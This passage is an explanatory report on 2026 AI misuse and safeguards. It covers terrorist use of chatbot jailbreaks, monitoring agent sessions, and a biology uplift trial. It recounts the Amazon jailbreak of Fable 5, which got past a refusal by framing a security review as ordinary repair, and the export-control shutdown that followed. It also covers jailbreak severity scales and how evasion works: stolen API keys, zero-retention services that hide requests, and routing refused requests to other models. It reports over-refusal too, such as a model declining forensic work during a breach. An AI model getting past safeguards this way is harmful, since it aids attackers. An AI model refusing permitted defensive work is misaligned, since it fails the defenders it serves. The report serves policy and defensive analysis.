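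Interviewees also described jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and using multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State group had reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders. Explaining AI's appeal, one former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

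The interviews are good evidence that the group took AI seriously enough to organise training and dedicated units. They are weaker evidence that AI made its attacks deadlier, because a former member's memory can't establish exactly what a chatbot answered or whether the answer was correct. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, but the former members described their earlier time in the group, and therefore older models.

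### What changes when a model uses tools

An agent can cause harm directly, through steps that each look harmless, whereas a chatbot's answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps fraudulently advertised these people as real, but no single exchange revealed this, and the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service.

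Checking each step separately also produces too many false alarms. Talos describes two sessions in which an agent took more than 4,200 actions in total. Suppose a classifier checks every action and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, about the refusal rate of Anthropic's January 2026 system. The chance of at least one wrong block in a harmless session of 2,100 actions is

1 − 0.9995^2,100 ≈ 65%

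A developer could loosen the classifier to avoid this, but it would then miss more attacks.

A monitor that evaluates the whole session can combine weak signals. Suppose one session in 100,000 is an attack, and each step is twice as likely to occur in an attack as in ordinary work. If the steps are independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds of an attack by 2^10, or about 1,000, which raises its probability to about 1%. Twenty steps raise it to about 91%.

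This works only if attackers behave differently from everyone else. If a hired security tester is as likely as a criminal to take each step, monitoring more steps doesn't change the odds that the user is a criminal, and the developer has to know who authorised the work.

Blocking one answer may also fail to prevent misuse. A model may already have written most of the program before it objects, as in the Talos case. An agent can also be set up to try another method or another model after a refusal.

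### Defences for models that act

Developers have responded by monitoring conversations and accounts together. The individual tasks in the 2025 espionage campaign looked harmless, but the campaign's length and persistence eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers differ from others in how they organise agents, rather than in technical skill, and extended its activation probes to cover high-risk patterns of behaviour.

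Attackers can avoid this kind of monitoring by using someone else's account. For a month, the French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, which give a customer's software access to a model, and mixed the attack traffic with the real customers' traffic. An account with a good history may therefore hide an attack better than a new one.

Attackers can also try to keep developers from having the records they need for monitoring. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with no data retention to hide the content of their requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.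 Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biology help safely.

Verified access addresses authorisation more directly. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins or search for new ones. Such work can lead to painkillers or poisons, and the classifiers let most of it through by design because they targeted known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could allow the benefits of this work while preventing the harm, and that only programmes for trusted users could offer such help safely.

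Security professionals need verified access too. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, a model refused to analyse forensic data while Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was dealing with a breach in July 2026, and this delayed the company's response. Verification helps in an emergency only if the defender has arranged it beforehand. Verified access also attracts attackers, and Anthropic reports that some groups have already tried to reach restricted models through companies with special access.

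Developers can also limit an agent's tools, for example by letting it inspect a website but not change it. One model in the Talos logs set a similar limit itself, agreeing to confirm flaws by reading data but refusing to create or delete anything on a live system. Limits on the user's own computer do little against a malicious user, who can remove them. One operator had approved 121 kinds of command in advance so that the agent could work with few interruptions. Limits on the user's computer are better at protecting honest users from an agent's mistakes or from prompt injection. A developer has more control when the agent runs on the developer's own computers, and could require proof of ownership before the agent touches an outside system. Even then, an attacker can ask the model for code and run it elsewhere.

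### How much difference a model makes

The reports of misuse lack a comparison group, so they can't establish what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) included one in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial roughly represents an attacker who has already got past such classifiers.

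From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

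The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from these models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible.

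The models used in the trial are now old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and gained access to GPT-5 in August. The trial suggests that Opus 4 offered novices less help than Anthropic had feared when it released the model with extra protections, but the result can't be applied to Fable 5 or to people who are better at using AI. The trial also didn't measure how much a model could help a trained biologist.

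*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to a catastrophic attack. Even if a model solved the laboratory problems, attackers would still need materials and organisation, and groups that depend on local support have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. That restraint isn't universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that some former Boko Haram members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

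Hacking has fewer such barriers, because an agent can both write and run the program. The documented hacking cases include victims and stolen data, whereas Anthropic presents its biology cases as evidence of worrying research, not of an imminent attack. For now, the argument for safeguards in cybersecurity rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while in biology it rests on how severe an attack could be and how quickly models are improving.

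### Can attackers just switch models?

If a well-defended model refuses, an attacker can try a weaker one or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. On this view, defending one model achieves little and mostly inconveniences honest users.

Attackers do switch models when one refuses. In the Talos logs, one attacker spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The operator of the chikungunya platform automated the switch, so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead.

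The usual reply is that the most capable models offer more, so forcing an attacker to use a weaker one reduces the harm. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the best model and a 2% chance with the best alternative. If safeguards on the best model stop the attacker 90% of the time, the overall chance of success is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The safeguards have prevented nearly three-quarters of the successes. But if the alternative offers a 9% chance of success, the overall chance is 9.1%, so the safeguards have made very little difference.

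One of Anthropic's cases fits the more hopeful calculation. A researcher working on adapting bird flu to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that these weaker models provided mostly clerical help. Attackers' choices also suggest that capability matters to them. Axios reports that the hackers Talos studied used mostly closed models, even though uncensored ones were available. They may have preferred the closed models for their quality, but if falsely claiming permission was usually enough to get those models to help, they had little reason to switch.

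The reply fails when the weaker model is capable enough for the task. The uncensored model in the Telegram case helped the attacker copy a database with more than 1,300 users. The reply also fails when another developer offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities by collecting its answers as training data. Fable's safeguards frustrated the attempt, so Zhipu turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's best model, which it judged less protected.

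An attacker can also combine a strong model with a weak one, giving the harmless-looking work to the strong model and the rest to the weak one. Claude wrote much of the code that the chikungunya platform used to send biology questions elsewhere, because the operator described the project as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also continued to help edit the research. The simple calculation doesn't cover this case, since the attacker gets some benefit from the strong model without needing it to answer a forbidden question.

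Copying can also shrink the gap between models. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities, even when those answers contain little about dangerous subjects, but does not inherit the stronger model's safeguards. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a copying campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba.

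## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, the main dispute was also over whether an attacker could get the same help from another model. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic answered that weaker models found the same flaws. Officials feared that the public could now access the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model.

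### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Glasswing gave companies time to repair their systems first. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing these abilities.

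Testers had attacked the safeguards before the launch. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public reward programme drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got further and within a few hours had a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it could make the model take several malicious steps in a row, though not complete a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a short testing period.

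The Wall Street Journal identified Amazon's researchers as the source of the later jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

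Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. In Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked the company for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its security advice and that it doesn't share the details.

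On Friday, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

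### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public accounts of Amazon's report come from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to examine the code when they described the task as a security review, but cooperated when they called it ordinary repair. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps. The safeguards apparently reacted more to the stated purpose of the request than to the work it involved.

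Anthropic's later account makes the finding look somewhat more serious. On 12 June, the company described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but on 30 June it wrote that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may have meant the same output when she wrote of test scripts, since a script can check a fix by attempting the attack it should stop.

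### Why finding flaws is hard to classify

Both repairing a program and breaking into it require finding its flaws first. Even a finished repair can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new may reveal the weakness in systems that haven't been updated. A model that refused to look for flaws would help attackers less, but it would also be of little use to the people who maintain the software.

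After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains the model's safety classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
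| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Generally allow, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The categories depend on how much a task helps attackers compared with defenders, not on whether criminals ever do it. Security teams also practise taking data out of a network and hiding from antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits both because they help attackers far more than defenders.

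Finding flaws appears in two categories. Anthropic wants to block what it calls "high-uplift" searches, which find flaws that other widely available models can't. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and repair it too. This distinction is a sensible measure of added danger, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. Before the model examines the code, nobody may know whether it contains an obvious flaw or one that only a top expert would notice. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

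Amazon's technique exploited this overlap. Repairing a known flaw is benign, but a request to repair code without a list of its flaws also involves searching for unknown ones, which is dual use.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can write, as it does for flaws they can find. Its argument that the demonstration was harmless therefore depends more on the demonstration adding no new capability than on the type of output.

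### How the safety margin works

The safety margin, Anthropic's practice of blocking some probably harmless requests, can stop a dangerous request even when an attacker has disguised it. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and a dangerous request scores 80. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 30 points, so the dangerous request now scores 50. It would get through if the classifier blocked only scores above 70, but not if it blocked everything above 40.

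With the stricter limit, the disguise still works on milder requests. It lowers a score of 60 to 30, so the model answers a request that its classifier should have blocked, but the answer is unlikely to help anyone do harm. The stricter limit also blocks every undisguised request that scores between 40 and 70, including those from honest programmers. A disguise that took 50 points off would lower the dangerous request to 30 and get it past the stricter classifier too.

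Anthropic uses this picture to rank the three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak stays within the safety margin, or sometimes reaches ambiguous work such as looking for flaws. Anthropic put Amazon's technique here, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak is usually of low to moderate severity, in Anthropic's view, because an attacker who needs any other dangerous help has to find another technique.
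- A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return.

The UK institute's jailbreak doesn't clearly fit any of these. It worked on requests about exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and it extended to malicious actions, so "minor" seems too mild. But it didn't get the model to carry out a complete attack. On 12 June, Anthropic stated that nobody had disclosed even a "concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result". This statement is hard to reconcile with the institute's result unless "harmful result" means a completed attack or help that other models can't give.

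A wider margin also tends to produce more reports of jailbreaks, because blocking more harmless work makes it easier to find a request that the model should have refused but didn't. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 search ordinary code for simple flaws whenever someone asked, Amazon's researchers would have had nothing to bypass.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's main public account the next day. According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had said it posed no serious risk and refused to fix it. He added that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted the problem solved. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked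 at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

Lutnick's letter focused on officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

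On this view, what Amazon's researchers found in their sample code matters less. Only the safeguards keep the public from using the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and a gap that lets through an easy task might also let through a hard one.

Distrust had been growing before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Albergotti reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but could not establish how the White House had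 learned of this. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require such a review. The government has not publicly detailed what its evaluation found.

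### Anthropic's case and the outside experts

Anthropic tested less capable models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

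The company also objected to the standard it thought the government was applying. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. That argument is overstated if officials meant to apply the standard only to models at the level of Mythos, as one official told Axios. But the standard would still be a serious problem for those models, since Anthropic and many outside experts doubt that anyone can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass.

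Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and went further, denying that the researchers had bypassed anything, because defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence, and that foreign and open-weight models would soon match it. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report, has long experience of vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their support is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the jailbreak could do.

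Anthropic's retests are good evidence that Amazon's report revealed little an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't show how much more the technique could have obtained. Code with known or planted flaws is suitable for testing whether the safeguards respond. But a weaker model can solve the same exercise, so the results can't show how well Fable 5 would have done on harder code. A direct test of the government's worry would use the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find and check whether the classifiers intervened. Anthropic has published no such test of the original safeguards. It does report that researchers at CAISI, which Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

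The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that Anthropic's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, while an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

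### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement on 26 June, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

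The version with fewer safeguards returned before the heavily protected one. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because the government knew who the partners were, while Fable 5 depended on its classifiers to prevent misuse by strangers.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

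### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier that recognises the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

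Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report, so someone repeating the researchers' exercise might still get the same result. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine work, the classifier prevents very little harm. It is more valuable if the technique could also have been used to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find, as the government feared.

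Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained about the original safeguards. SC Media quotes a research head at IBM who found that Fable 5 rejected any request remotely connected with cybersecurity, even one to read a blog post.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the fix had caused the harm she predicted. She wrote that most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use Fable 5 and put up with its interruptions, or accept answers from a weaker model. She also expected other US developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Attackers could still use GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

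Her criticism is strongest for routine repair, where a blocked request delays a defender but a determined attacker has alternatives. It is weaker for the most difficult flaws, because if only a Mythos-level model can find them, attackers have no substitute yet, and delaying them even briefly gives Glasswing partners time to make repairs. However, much of the disruption from the new classifier seems to fall on routine work.

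### What changed for later releases

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised to give designated government partners expanded pre-release access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The partners will be able to test both the models and their safeguards, working alongside Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to hand over the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and to provide computing power for government research.

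Anthropic had already worked with US officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the government was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That work didn't prevent the June order. The new arrangement gives officials more access, but it can prevent another sudden withdrawal only if they and the developer agree beforehand on which weaknesses are acceptable.

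According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

The effects reached other developers while Fable 5 was still offline. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

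Giving the government early access to a model is still formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before releasing it. One person familiar with the order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they don't share them early.

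The legal basis for that threat is uncertain. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had never before used this power, which a 2018 law gave it over emerging technologies. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, doesn't count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

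Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The company pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

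## Severity scores, reporting and legal duties, July to December 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called the Amazon researchers' jailbreak minor, but the US government treated it as a reason to restrict the model. The two sides had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. With a shared measure, they could have argued about specific facts, such as whether other models gave the same help. Developers could also use such a measure to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

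Software security already has a severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI developers need an equivalent because they will never eliminate jailbreaks, just as programmers never eliminated software flaws. It cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt.

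### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models give the same help | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
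| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

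Capability gain depends on how much the answers help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker has to know about prompting language models. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists ten possible flaws in a program and only one is real, the attacker needs the expertise to tell which one.

Graders add the four scores, and the total determines the level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

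If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. A zero on any other axis just adds nothing to the total. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common way to attack websites through their databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

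Adding the scores can hide important differences. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives expert-level help might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A partly known technique that offers slightly more than existing tools might score 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the same axes. Both total 6, but most defenders would worry much more about the first.

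Anthropic's draft treats the calculated severity level as a minimum, which graders can raise but not lower. They can raise it if an answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if the developer has no quick fix because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

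### Why the same behaviour can score high or zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021.

If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a serious flaw before defenders could repair it. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

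A CJS level can go out of date, because capability gain falls as other tools catch up and discoverability rises if someone publishes the technique. A developer that graded a jailbreak in July might need to grade it again in December.

The comparison with other tools also creates an awkward incentive. If graders count whatever an attacker can get from other companies' models, including jailbroken ones, then one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. Each score would still correctly describe what an additional jailbreak gives an attacker. But if every developer relied on these scores, each could call its own jailbreaks minor because other companies' models were just as easy to break.

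The rule supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute. The technique would probably score at or near zero because weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Officials who worried about what else the technique could unlock might still dispute that score.

### Other scoring systems

The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own framework in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its framework is more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft.

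0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, had already developed a different kind of score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM reflect how many vendors and models the technique affects, RT reflects how well it adapts to different subjects, and FD reflects how dangerous the answers are. The weights add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 10.

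Two-fifths of 0DIN's score depends on how many vendors and models are vulnerable, a factor that has no axis in Anthropic's draft. 0DIN also has no rule like the one for zero capability gain, so in an extreme case, a jailbreak that worked on every model and subject would get 7 out of 10 even if its answers scored zero for danger. 0DIN's score is useful for ranking techniques that a bounty programme might buy, while the CJS scale is meant to estimate how much a technique helps an attacker.

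Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. This distinguishes an alarming request that produced a useless answer from a mild request that produced a working attack. They also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures, which neither of the other scores measures.

According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies relied on CVSS for years to decide how quickly to repair software, although the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a method that includes these factors. Resilient Cyber expects people to misuse jailbreak severity scores in the same way. A technique that works on a customer service chatbot is much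 more dangerous when the same model can operate a company's servers, but the technique would have the same CJS level.

### Can developers grade themselves?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak damages that reputation. Resilient Cyber doubts that outsiders will trust a framework run by the companies whose models it rates. The Frontier Model Forum's involvement only partly addresses this doubt, since its executive director describes the Forum as industry-supported in Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*.

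Public criteria reduce the problem. An outsider who knows the technique can repeat the scoring, and a developer using the CJS scale can't lower the calculated level because the result is embarrassing. But the developer can still give low scores on the individual axes, and a single zero for capability gain ends the process. The capability gain score is also the easiest to influence without lying. A developer could test weaker models on the simplest examples in a report, truthfully say that they all succeeded, and never try the harder tasks on which its own model might do better.

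Outside graders have interests too. Researchers who earn more for severe findings have a reason to overstate severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. The Resilient Cyber article favours a scoring system from OWASP, a software security organisation, and was written by a founding member of that project. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST, so it at least depends less on any one company.

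Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers who dispute a grade appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such decisions in published statistics. This seems a practical compromise because it leaves the developer in charge of urgent fixes but makes repeated undergrading visible.

FAR.AI has also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, using only defences that some developers already have in place. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents the standard and ranks models by how much they cost to jailbreak. Because the ranking comes from outside the developers, it doesn't depend on how they grade individual reports.

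*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give the government a much larger role. NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks. The scheme would classify models rather than jailbreaks, so it would still need something like the CJS scale to judge whether a particular failure mattered.

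### The problem of reporting a jailbreak

Someone has to report a jailbreak before others can grade it. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an early private programme that let invited researchers do this, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar programme for classifiers that the company had not yet deployed.

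According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons. A researcher had to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings without seeing the company's grading rules. Anthropic's non-disclosure terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed, and OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anyone who was not accepted, or who refused to sign, had no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had sometimes relied on personal contacts to get a company's attention.

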